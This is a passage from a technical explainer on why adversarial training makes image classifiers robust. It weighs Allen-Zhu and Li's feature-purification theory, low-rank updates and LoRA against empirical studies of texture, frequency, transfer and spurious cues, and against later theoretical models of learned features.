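The first term measures how badly the features rebuild the target. The second adds a penalty for every nonzero coefficient, so most coefficients in the solution are exactly zero. With a larger λ, the Lasso uses fewer features and rebuilds the target less accurately. Varying λ therefore shows how many features are needed to rebuild the target to a given accuracy.

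In the worked example, rebuilding the best perturbation takes about a million coefficients with the mixtures in place and about 256 once they are removed. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions differ in the predicted direction. A small number of features is enough to rebuild images and the perturbations of robust networks fairly well, but the perturbations of clean-trained networks need many more.

This is better evidence than the pictures because it measures density numerically, and in learned features instead of pixels. However, learned image features are mostly smooth, local patterns, so almost anything that resembles pixel noise is hard to build from a few of them, and random noise would give a similar result. The test therefore shows that perturbations against clean-trained networks are not sparse in the learned features, but a dense mixture of those features is only one possible explanation.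 A fragile pattern that predicts the label and is unrelated to the learned features would also need many coefficients.

### Training only a low-rank update

The fourth version of the paper, from June 2022, adds an experiment testing a more specific consequence of the theory. If every neuron in a layer contains a small copy of the same mixture, adversarial training should be able to remove all the copies with one simple change.

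To see why, put the weight vectors of a layer into a matrix W with one row per neuron. In the worked example, each row consists of the neuron's own dictionary vector plus 0.000256 of every other one. Apart from its own entry, the unwanted part is the same in every row. If some dictionary vectors count against the label instead of towards it, the mixture has the opposite sign in some rows, but each row still contains a multiple of a single vector v. Removing the mixtures therefore means subtracting

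c·vᵀ

where the list c gives the amount to subtract from each row. A matrix of this form has rank 1. In the example, c and v contain two million numbers between them, while W has a million rows and a million columns, or a trillion entries.

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products of two vectors that add up to it. By Theorem 5.3, adversarial training changes the weights only slightly in total, but this doesn't imply that the change has low rank, since a small random adjustment to every weight would have full rank. The low-rank prediction comes from the reason behind the theorem, which is that the mixtures in different neurons line up.

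Allen-Zhu and Li started from a clean-trained ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual width. They kept its weights fixed and adversarially trained only a low-rank update, a matrix added to those weights. A rank-1 update, with about 1/160 as many parameters as the full network, recovered over 80% of the attainable robust accuracy. An update with about 5% as many parameters as the full network recovered over 90%.

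An update's parameter count is proportional to its rank, so 5% corresponds to a rank of about eight. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first direction in each layer, and the next several add relatively little. It is not surprising that more than one direction helps, since the theorem deals with two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. If each class contributes its own mixture, a layer could need as many as ten directions.

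This is probably the strongest of the experiments. It does not rely on visual judgments of images, and restricting the update limits which changes training can make, whereas stopping early only limits how far the weights move in one run. Learning a new set of robust features with a single direction per layer would presumably be hard. The restricted update still gives most of the robustness, which suggests that the clean-trained weights already contain most of what a robust network needs. Because a gap remains, adversarial training may also add some new features, especially in networks trained for longer or with more data.

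### The link to LoRA

The same kind of update is common in language models, where it is called LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation". Hu, Shen and colleagues, including Allen-Zhu and Li, introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, the further training of a general model on a particular task.

LoRA keeps a trained weight matrix W₀ fixed and replaces it by

W₀ + BA

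where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If they share a dimension of r, the product has rank at most r. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the update is zero at first and the model begins exactly where its earlier training left it. After fine-tuning, BA can be added to W₀ once and for all, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

The saving is larger than in the ResNet, because language models have wider matrices. GPT-3, the largest model in the paper, has 175 billion parameters and a width of 12,288. A square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries, while a rank-1 update to it can be stored as 24,576 numbers. Hu and colleagues applied the updates only to the attention layers, which combine information from different words of a text. Each attention layer has four matrices, called query, key, value and output. The table gives the accuracy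 of GPT-3 on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions in English into database queries.

| Matrices updated | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Query and value | 73.4% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| All four | 74.1% | 74.0% | 73.9% |

Fine-tuning all of GPT-3's parameters gave 73.8%. A rank-1 update to the query and value matrices came within half a point of that, with 4.7 million trainable parameters.

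Hu and colleagues attribute the idea for LoRA to earlier evidence that large trained models can adapt by changing in only a small number of dimensions, rather than to the theory of feature purification. They mention the 2020 paper once, in their survey of related work, as a theoretical result suggesting that low-rank adaptation could be useful for adversarial training. The experiment that supports this appeared a year after LoRA.

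LoRA's success also makes the ResNet result less distinctive. A rank-one update to each adapted matrix is nearly enough for GPT-3 to learn to write database queries, and nobody explains that by the removal of dense mixtures. Low-rank updates seem to work in many cases where a trained network already has most of the abilities that a new task needs. Hu and colleagues do not expect them to work everywhere, for example on a task in a language that the model was not trained on. So the ResNet experiment supports the broad part of the principle, that adversarial training builds mainly on what clean training has learned, but gives less support to the specific claim about mixtures.

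The effect of an update on the existing weights could distinguish the two. Hu and colleagues examined a rank-4 update to a query matrix in the middle of GPT-3. The update had a size of 6.91 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), compared with 61.95 for the original matrix. But the original matrix had a size of only 0.32 in the directions that the update used. Fine-tuning had therefore amplified directions that were already present but weak by a factor of about 21.5.

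Purification, by contrast, has to cancel a mixture already in the weights, so its update should be about as large as the original matrix in the direction it uses, and opposite in sign. In the worked example, the ratio is close to 1. According to Microsoft Research, the mixture in a neuron correlates strongly with the average of the neuron's inputs but only weakly with any particular input. If rank-1 adversarial training works by purification, the direction it learns in each layer should also resemble the average input to that layer.

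## Which image features adversarially trained networks use, measured from 2019 to 2025

Allen-Zhu and Li compared neurons' weights before and after adversarial training. Other groups mostly tested clean-trained and adversarially trained networks on altered images and recorded which alterations hurt each network's performance. Their results are also relevant to feature purification. If adversarial training only removes a small residue from each neuron, the network should keep using much the same patterns but be less sensitive to noise. If it switches the network to different features, the network should lose some of the abilities that clean training gives and gain others.

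### Shape and texture

Image classifiers trained without adversarial examples tend to rely on surface texture, whereas people rely on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) tested this with images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training changes this preference. On each of three datasets, they trained nine ResNet-18s against attacks of different kinds and strengths, and one on clean images. They also underfitted a network on clean images so that its clean accuracy was close to that of the adversarially trained networks. Without this control, any difference might only reflect the lower accuracy of adversarially trained networks.

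They then altered the test images in three ways. Stylizing repaints an image in the style of a random painting, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the outlines. Saturating pushes every pixel towards its minimum or maximum value, with a similar effect. Shuffling cuts the image into a grid of patches and rearranges them, which breaks up the outlines and keeps the texture. The table gives results for Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Each network's accuracy is measured only on images it classified correctly before the change.

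| Alteration | Clean training | Clean training, underfitted | Adversarial training, l-infinity radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylized | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Extreme saturation | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 patches | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 patches | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

The adversarially trained network did better on images that kept their outlines and worse on those that kept only texture. The underfitted network also lost accuracy on shuffled images, so lower accuracy explains part of that result, but it gained little or nothing on the other two kinds of image. The adversarially trained network's advantage on stylized images is small here but larger on Tiny ImageNet, a set of low-resolution photographs (18.8% against 7.3%).

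All the networks for these two datasets started from weights pretrained on clean ImageNet images. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem assumes a similar starting point, but the networks still differed clearly in which image features they relied on most.

But using less texture does not by itself make a network robust. One of the Tiny ImageNet networks, trained on one-step attacks at radius 8/255, had a robust accuracy of 0.01%, which looks like catastrophic overfitting. It still classified 15.1% of the stylized images correctly, twice as many as the clean-trained network.

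Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, repeated the comparison on the full ImageNet with three architectures. On images with conflicting cues, the clean-trained networks classified by shape 22% to 26% of the time, and the networks adversarially trained at l2 radius 3 did so 65% to 70% of the time. These figures exclude images where a network's prediction matched neither cue, which made up at least a quarter of the 1,200.

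The two ResNet-50s also differed widely on altered versions of images that both had classified correctly. Adversarial training raised accuracy on silhouettes from 4.0% to 22.3% and lowered it on shuffled images from 58.0% to 34.5%. The pattern has exceptions; for example, the adversarially trained GoogLeNet did slightly worse than its clean-trained counterpart on stylized images.

Other kinds of training have a similar effect. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images classified by shape 81% of the time, and *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that ordinary colour distortion, noise and blur during training also reduce texture bias substantially. Networks may rely more on shape whenever training makes fine texture unreliable, so the shift alone is weak evidence about how adversarial training works.

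### What individual neurons detect

Chen and colleagues also matched each first-layer filter of the clean-trained AlexNet with the most similar filter in the adversarially trained one. Some pairs had rank correlations as high as 0.93, and the adversarially trained filter was usually smoother. They measured roughness by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights. With adversarial training, its average fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20. When they added random noise to the images, the smooth AlexNet filters blocked most of it.

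This resembles purification and matches the first-layer images that Allen-Zhu and Li published. But the adversarially trained filters were also less varied. Many of their edge detectors were black and white, while the clean-trained AlexNet's were colourful, so some features had apparently disappeared.

For deeper layers, Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a neuron is active with regions that people have labelled. Each neuron gets the best-fitting of about 1,400 concept labels. The adversarially trained GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the clean-trained one, but 20% fewer detectors of whole objects and 26% fewer of object parts. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors than its clean-trained counterpart.

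The adversarially trained networks rely on shape, yet they contain more texture detectors. To find out what these neurons do, Chen and colleagues switched off one neuron at a time and counted how many conflicting-cue images changed class. In the clean-trained AlexNet, switching off a texture neuron affected almost twice as many texture-based decisions as shape-based ones. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, it affected both about equally. A neuron labelled "striped" may therefore detect a simple pattern that also helps to trace outlines.

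The average AlexNet neuron responded to 22.4 concepts after adversarial training, compared with 26.1 after clean training. Purification could produce this drop, because a neuron that no longer mixes in other features should respond to fewer unrelated inputs. The loss of dog detectors is harder to explain by purification. Chen and colleagues put the overall shift towards colours and textures at 10% to 15% of neurons. Purification and replacement could therefore both be occurring, with most kinds of feature surviving and a minority being replaced by simpler ones. Because the networks were trained separately, the comparison cannot show what happened to any particular neuron.

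### Coarse and fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour and high frequencies carry fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an l2 norm of 4. The network trained on clean images made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and increased them somewhat at the lowest.

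Common kinds of image damage showed the same trade-off. Adversarial training raised accuracy under shot noise, a grainy high-frequency disturbance, from 68% to 83%, but lowered it in simulated fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, from 90% to 73%. Accuracy on clean images fell less, from 96% to 87%.

Zhang and Zhu tested networks on Caltech-256 images that kept only the low frequencies or only the high ones. The adversarially trained network classified 71.1% of the low-frequency images correctly, and the clean-trained network 15.8%. On the high-frequency images, the figures were 3.6% and 16.5%.

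The high frequencies that adversarial training suppresses contain useful information. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images containing only high frequencies. Accuracy exceeded 50%, even though the images were almost invisible to people. They suggest that these patterns are related to those in the relabelled-image experiment. A network that stops using high frequencies loses predictive features as well as noise, as Ilyas and colleagues' account implies.

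The perturbations that fooled the clean-trained network were spread evenly over all frequencies, and the network was fragile at nearly all of them. Non-robust features are therefore not simply high-frequency ones, and blurring the input would not protect the network. A dense mixture could produce this even spread, but so could many other patterns. After adversarial training, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like the images themselves, which may be why these perturbations look meaningful to people.

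Frequency also fails to predict some results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset and the architecture as well as the training method. The preference for low frequencies may therefore be weaker or stronger in networks not yet tested this way.

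### Recovering an image from its representation

The activations of a network's last hidden layer are often called its representation of an image. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tried to reconstruct an image from its representation in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019). They used gradient descent to alter a source image until its representation was as close as possible to that of a target image, as Ilyas and colleagues had done to build their "robustified" training images.

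With a clean-trained ResNet-50, the resulting image had nearly the same representation as the target but usually still looked like the source. With a ResNet-50 trained adversarially at l2 radius 3, the resulting image resembled the target whatever the source, even when the target's class was not in the training data. Raising a single coordinate of the representation could also make a recognisable pattern, such as stripes, appear in the image.

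Most of this evidence is visual, but Engstrom and colleagues also measured how closely they could match the target's representation while limiting the size of the change to the source image. A small change was enough for the clean-trained network, but the adversarially trained one needed a change much larger than the perturbations used in training, so the training had affected the network's behaviour far outside the radius it was meant to protect. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, later trained a simple network to reconstruct images directly from representations, and it also worked better with robust representations than with standard ones.

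Dense mixtures like those in the worked example would not be enough to explain this difference. Those mixtures all point the same way, so a dense perturbation raises or lowers every neuron's input together. To imitate another image, the attacker has to switch one set of neurons off and a different set on, which would take a perturbation about as long as the image itself. The clean-trained ResNet must therefore have many separate fragile directions. They could be different mixtures in different layers, or the predictive fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

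### Transfer to other image datasets

Transfer learning uses a network trained on one dataset as the starting point for another task. (This is different from the transfer of adversarial examples between networks.) The simplest version keeps all the hidden layers fixed and trains only a new linear classifier on their output, so the result depends on how useful the existing features are. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ImageNet, and more accurate ImageNet networks generally transfer better, so one might expect adversarially trained networks to transfer poorly.

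Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They compared the best clean-trained network with the best adversarially trained one on 12 datasets, choosing the l2 radius separately for each dataset. These are some of the results with fixed features.

| Dataset | Clean training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% |
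| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% |

When Salman and colleagues retrained all the layers on the new task, the gap became much smaller. On CIFAR-10, for example, the adversarially trained network reached 98.7% accuracy and the clean-trained network reached 97.7%.

The largest gains were on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose tiny images have to be enlarged to ImageNet size. Enlarged images contain little fine detail, which puts networks that depend on it at a disadvantage. The best radius was also about ten times larger for these two datasets than for most of the others. When Salman and colleagues shrank the other datasets' images to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, accuracy depended on the radius in almost the same way as for CIFAR. So part of the benefit seems to come from the match between image resolution and the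 scale of the features.

This does not explain the gains on sharper photographs, such as those of aircraft. Salman and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's work as possibly relevant, but call the reason for the better transfer an open problem. Purification would help explain why features can improve while ImageNet accuracy falls, since cleaner neurons might be more useful on new data. A switch to more general features would also help explain this. Chen and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, because the neurons in their adversarially trained networks detect simple patterns that many tasks could use.

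### Backgrounds and other spurious cues

Features that survive an attack can still be spurious, meaning that they correlate with the label but have nothing to do with what the object is. For example, a network can use sand to recognise a camel, because camels usually stand in deserts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) showed that adversarial training can make networks rely more on spurious features.

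One study tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with l2 attacks and half with l-infinity attacks. In one test, it replaced the background of each ImageNet object, first with a background from another image of the same class and then with a random one. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten l2-trained networks and five of the ten l-infinity-trained ones had a larger drop than clean-trained networks. For a ResNet-50 trained at l2 radius 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% after clean training.

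A linear model shows why the norm matters. Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of the real one in the training data. A weight of 1 on the real feature gives a perfect prediction, and so does a weight of 0.5 on each. An l2 attacker can move the prediction by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is ε in the first case and 0.71ε in the second. Using the spurious feature therefore reduces the attacker's effect, because the perturbation has to be split between two features. An l-infinity attacker can move the prediction by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ε in both cases. Against this attacker, the spurious feature helps only if it varies on a larger scale than the real one. If its scale is three times as large, a weight of 1/3 on it alone gives a perfect prediction, and the attacker's effect falls to ε/3.

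Moayeri and colleagues also tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green depending on their class. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the adversarially trained networks resisted attacks, as long as the test images had the same tints. A spurious feature can be robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because a small perturbation cannot undo it. On their account, adversarial training should give such a feature more weight. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem does not predict this increase, because all the dictionary vectors in their model are about equally reliable.

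The shift probably involves the hidden features, not only the last layer. In another of the tests, Moayeri and colleagues froze the hidden layers and trained a new last layer to tell land birds from water birds, in images where 95% of the birds had a matching background. Changing the background hurt all ten l2-trained networks and six of the ten l-infinity-trained ones more than it hurt the clean-trained networks. Every network got its new last layer in the same way, so the difference must come from the hidden features.

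Adversarially trained networks lose extra accuracy mainly when objects appear without their usual backgrounds. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, they lost more accuracy than their lower ImageNet scores would suggest. They showed no such extra loss on images with noise or blur, which leave the background in place. The evidence is weaker for l-infinity training, which did not reduce the networks' relative sensitivity to the important parts of the image in a test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

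### Features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), Wei, Guo and Wang followed networks through training, whereas the studies above compare finished networks. They found that the features a network uses keep changing as it trains. Some features help to recognise only one class, while others, such as wheels for cars and trucks, help to recognise several.

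Wei and colleagues measure the use of shared features at the network's last layer. The score for class i is a sum of terms g_j(x)·W_ij, where g_j(x) is the activation of feature j and W_ij is its weight for that class, so each term is one feature's contribution to the score. For each class, they average the list of terms over all the attacked test images of that class. They then compute the cosine of the angle between the averaged lists of two classes, and add up the positive cosines over all ordered pairs of different classes. Ten classes give 90 such pairs, so the total is at most 90.

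They trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on test images peaked after 108 passes and then declined, while it kept rising on training images. This is called robust overfitting, and it is gradual, unlike catastrophic overfitting. The table gives the sharing score, followed by robust accuracy, at three l-infinity radii.

| Point in training | Radius 8/255 | Radius 12/255 | Radius 16/255 |
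|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 passes | 16.7 / 36.9% | 15.6 / 29.8% | 14.4 / 23.8% |
| Most robust point | 25.6 / 47.8% | 18.9 / 38.7% | 17.5 / 31.3% |
| End of training | 9.0 / 42.5% | 8.7 / 34.1% | 8.4 / 28.1% |

At each radius, the score rises and falls with robust accuracy. The same decline appeared on two other datasets, with l2 attacks, and in a different type of network, a vision transformer. However, the score does not determine robustness by itself, since it is lower at the end of training than after ten passes, while robust accuracy is higher.

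Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the training labels. Wheels help to identify a car, but they also raise the score for "truck", which is penalised when the only label is "car". Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have. If so, labels that give some weight to similar classes should lessen the decline. When the network learned partly from another network's graded outputs, both the sharing score and robust accuracy stayed almost level after the peak.

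They also analyse a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other classes. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The true class's advantage over a given rival comes from its own feature and the one it shares with the third class. The loss is determined by the closest rival, so it depends on the weaker of the two shared features, whose mean is μ − σ/√π. An l-infinity attacker can reduce each feature's advantage by 2ε. Weight on shared features therefore reduces the loss only if 2ε is below μ − σ/√π, and weight on a class's own feature only if 2ε is below μ. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limits on ε are 0.36 for shared features and 0.5 for a class's own feature. Between these limits, adversarial training drops the shared features and keeps the others.

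According to a second theorem, shared features are still useful under attack, but this result applies to one rival class at a time. At radius 0.4 in this example, giving shared features the same weight as a class's own feature raises the chance of beating a particular rival from 66% to 71%, but lowers the chance of beating both, which correct classification requires, from 66% to 57%. The model therefore explains why a network would abandon shared features better than it explains why abandoning them makes the network less robust. The evidence for the loss of robustness is a correlation found in the experiments.

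The late loss of shared features doesn't fit purification, since the network is losing features that probably help it. Allen-Zhu and Li stopped adversarial training early, so their comparison of weights may cover only the first phase, before this loss. That phase is easier to reconcile with their theory. Adversarially trained networks had much higher sharing scores than clean-trained ones, possibly because purifying the neurons brought out similarities between classes that fragile components had hidden. But Wei and colleagues scored the clean-trained networks on unmodified images and the adversarially trained ones on attacked images, so the scores are not directly comparable.

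## Later proofs about which features training learns, 2022 to 2026

Measurements on trained networks suggest that adversarial training cleans some features and replaces others. Replacement cannot happen in the setting of Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, because every dictionary vector in their data is equally robust. Later proofs use different data. Some datasets contain separate fragile patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues believe photographs do. In others, all the patterns are robust, but gradient descent combines them into a fragile classifier.

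### Strong patterns in few patches, weak patterns in many

Yuanzhi Li, one of the two authors of the purification theory, later worked with Binghui Li on data that contain fragile patterns. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, treat an image as a list of patches. Each class y has a strong pattern u_y and a weak pattern v_y, and every patch of an image contains one of them:

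x_p = α·u_y + noise  or  x_p = β·v_y + noise

All the patterns have length one and are at right angles to each other. A strong patch might show a cat's ear, and a weak patch might show fur that blends into the background. Because β is about the size of the noise, a person would see only noise in the weak patch. A "feature" in this model is one of these patterns, not a neuron's weight vector.

The perturbation radius ε lies between β and α, so an attacker can replace the weak pattern in a patch with another class's weak pattern, but can only make the strong pattern fainter. This makes u_y a robust feature and v_y a non-robust one by assumption. Li and Li also assume many more weak patches than strong ones, so that the sum of β³ over the weak patches far exceeds the sum of α³ over the strong ones.

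The network has two layers. Each class has its own filters, which the network applies to every patch, and the score for a class is the sum of its filters' outputs. The activation function is zero for negative inputs, cubic for small positive inputs and linear for large ones.

Filters that point along either the strong or the weak patterns classify clean images almost perfectly. Only the strong patterns withstand an attack, so the network's robustness depends on which patterns its filters learn in training.

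### The growth race in clean training

In Li and Li's simulation, each image has one strong patch with α = 2 and 15 weak patches with β = 1. Suppose a filter has a component A along its class's strong pattern and a component B along the weak one. While both are small, the filter's output is (2A)³/3 on the strong patch and B³/3 on each weak patch. Gradient descent raises each component in proportion to the derivative of the total output:

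growth rate of A = 2³ · A² = 8A²

growth rate of B = 15 · 1³ · B² = 15B²

The strong patch counts as much as eight weak ones, but there are fifteen weak ones. Each component's growth rate also depends on the square of that component, so a small lead widens quickly. If A and B both start at 0.01, they grow as follows, with time in arbitrary units.

| Time | Weak pattern, B | Strong pattern, A |
|---|---|---|
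| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 6.6 | 1.000 | 0.021 |

B grows a hundredfold while A doubles. With an ordinary ReLU, both components would grow at a constant rate, and A would reach about 0.14 by the time B reached 1.

The weak patches now add 15/3 = 5 to the score of the correct class, and the strong patch adds about 0.00003. The loss and its gradient are close to zero, so A almost stops growing. An attacker with a radius of 1.2 can erase the weak pattern from all 15 patches, which leaves the network with almost no signal for the correct class.

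Theorem 4.3 extends this to many classes, noisy patches and a finite training set. After clean training, the network has nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The perturbation that fools it replaces the true class's weak pattern with another class's in every weak patch. This perturbation does not depend on the network's weights, so it would also fool other networks trained on the same data. This may be another reason why adversarial examples transfer.

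The result depends heavily on the density assumption. If the activation were quartic for small inputs, the strong patch in the example would count for 2⁴ = 16 weak ones, and the strong pattern would win from equal starting values. Even with the cubic activation, B wins only if its starting value is more than 8/15 of A's.

### How the attack changes the race

In Li and Li's version of adversarial training, the attacker takes one large gradient step on the input and then limits it to the allowed radius. This changes little at first, because the gradient with respect to a weak patch is proportional to B³. While B is small, the perturbation is tiny and the network still learns the weak pattern faster, as before.

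The simulation uses a step size of 1,000. If one filter dominates, the perturbation of a weak patch reaches 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1 when B reaches 0.1, which is enough to erase the pattern. The filter then has nothing to learn from the weak patches, and B levels off just below 0.1. The scores are still small, so the loss remains high and A continues to grow from about 0.02. The attack on the strong patch also grows, but it can only lower α from 2 to 0.8. This reduces the growth rate of A from 8A² to about 0.5A², but never to zero, so the strong pattern eventually overtakes the weak one.

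Li and Li's simulation shows the same two phases. For about the first 150 of 1,000 passes through the data, the adversarially trained network has perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The network then starts to learn the strong pattern, and its robust accuracy starts to rise at the same time.

Li and Li prove in Theorem 4.4 that adversarial training from random weights produces a network that relies on the strong patterns. The network classifies nearly all new images correctly under every perturbation within the radius, even though training used only one-step attacks. They leave deeper networks and training with PGD to future work.

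### Checks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Nobody can directly identify the strong and weak patterns in a photograph, so Li and Li used the activation-matching method that Ilyas and colleagues had developed to make "robustified" images. They made a set of "non-robust" images using a clean-trained reference network and a set of "robust" images using an adversarially trained one. A new network's accuracy on each set is meant to show how well it has learned that kind of feature. SVHN, the third dataset in the table, contains photographs of house numbers.

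| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on non-robust images | Accuracy on robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN, clean | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
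| SVHN, adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

All the differences match the direction the theorems predict, but the evidence that adversarial training suppresses fragile features is much stronger than the evidence that it strengthens robust ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the non-robust images falls by 81 points, to about chance, while accuracy on the robust images rises by less than seven. The clean-trained network already classifies 61% of the robust images correctly, so clean training seems to learn robust features much better on photographs than in the patch model.

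The drop on non-robust images also results partly from the test's design. A small change to an image, similar to an attack, is enough to match a clean-trained network's activations, and adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such changes. The drop would occur whether the change exploited a predictive pattern in the data or a dense mixture in the reference network's neurons.

Li and Li also used the clean-trained and robust reference networks to make perturbations that pushed CIFAR-10 images from one class towards another. When tested on a separate clean-trained network, perturbations from the clean-trained reference produced the target class 54% to 80% of the time, depending on the pair of classes, while those from the robust reference did so 1% to 11% of the time. Li and Li conclude that adversarial examples come mainly from non-robust features. But adversarial examples often transfer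 between clean-trained networks whatever their cause, so the result does not favour this explanation over others.

### Replacement or purification

The patch model does not fit Allen-Zhu and Li's purification principle, because adversarial training in this model learns a new robust feature and largely abandons a fragile one. In the example, clean training produces a filter with A = 0.02 and B = 1, while adversarial training ends with a filter whose A is about 1 and whose B is about 0.1. The cosine similarity between the two filters is about 0.12, but the principle requires a value close to 1.

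Both theorems can be true because they assume different data. In the sparse coding model, the fragile part of a neuron is left over from training, and removing it does not remove any pattern the network needs. In the patch model, the fragile pattern is in the images, and a network that has learned only that pattern has no robust feature to purify.

Allen-Zhu and Li begin adversarial training from a clean-trained network, while Li and Li begin from random weights. Neither theorem covers training on its own data from the other starting point.

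The CIFAR-10 results seem to fit each model only partly. The large drop on non-robust images fits the patch model, if those images contain real fragile patterns. The small gain on robust images fits purification better, as does Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a rank-1 update to a clean-trained ResNet recovers most of the attainable robustness. Neither model explains why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 95.74% to 86.28%, because each allows a network that is almost perfectly accurate and robust. A model that explained this fall would need fragile patterns that contain information about the label that the robust ones lack, as in the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues.

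### Clustered data and averaged features

A network can also become fragile when every pattern in the data is robust and none is hidden in noise. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that form k clusters in d dimensions, with centres μ₁ to μ_k that have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each class has a fixed share of the clusters. The clusters are far apart, so a robust classifier exists, with one neuron per cluster and a threshold that keeps each neuron off for inputs from other clusters.

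Frei and colleagues prove that clean training of a two-layer ReLU network, using gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does not find this classifier. Earlier work shows that once such a network fits its training data, its weights approach a direction that satisfies certain conditions for separating the classes by a wide margin with small weights. Frei and colleagues show that every network meeting these conditions is accurate on new data, but an attacker can change its prediction on most inputs with a perturbation of length about √(d/k). The robust classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. The result holds for networks of any width.

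*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent over a finite number of steps, assuming that the cluster centres are exactly at right angles to each other and the starting weights are very small. It proves that every neuron that counts towards the positive class ends up pointing along the average of all the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative class. This confirms, in this setting, a conjecture by Min and Vidal.

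The averaging happens because the labels don't distinguish between clusters of the same class. The noise in an input has about the same norm as a cluster centre, so at the start of training each neuron is active on some inputs from every cluster. Gradient descent adds all the positive inputs to a positive neuron's weights and subtracts the negative ones. The neuron soon responds to every positive cluster, and all of them continue to shape its weights.

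For example, let d = 10,000 and k = 100, with 50 clusters in each class, and ignore the noise. Each centre has length 100. On an input at a positive centre, the averaging network computes

ReLU(⟨sum of positive centres, x⟩) − ReLU(⟨sum of negative centres, x⟩) = 10,000 − 0

An attacker can subtract 1% of every positive centre and add 1% of every negative one. The first term falls by 50 × 100 = 5,000 and the second rises by 5,000, so the score falls to zero. This perturbation has length √100 × 1 = 10, a tenth of the input's length. In the robust network, an attacker would need a perturbation of length 50 just to switch off the one neuron that responds to this input.

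Frei and colleagues point out that the same perturbation, up to its sign, works for nearly every input and for every network that training might produce. Their data therefore reproduce both transfer between networks and "universal" perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images. They also note that if the clusters are tight, labeling each input like its nearest training example is both accurate and robust. So the vulnerability comes from how gradient descent trains the network, not from a fragile pattern that every accurate classifier must use.

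The attack resembles the dense perturbation in the sparse coding model, but the mixture is the whole neuron with clustered data and only a small part of each neuron in sparse coding. The average of 50 cluster centres has a cosine of only about 0.14 with any one of them, so making an averaging neuron robust would require learning a new feature. Neither paper proves what adversarial training does in this case.

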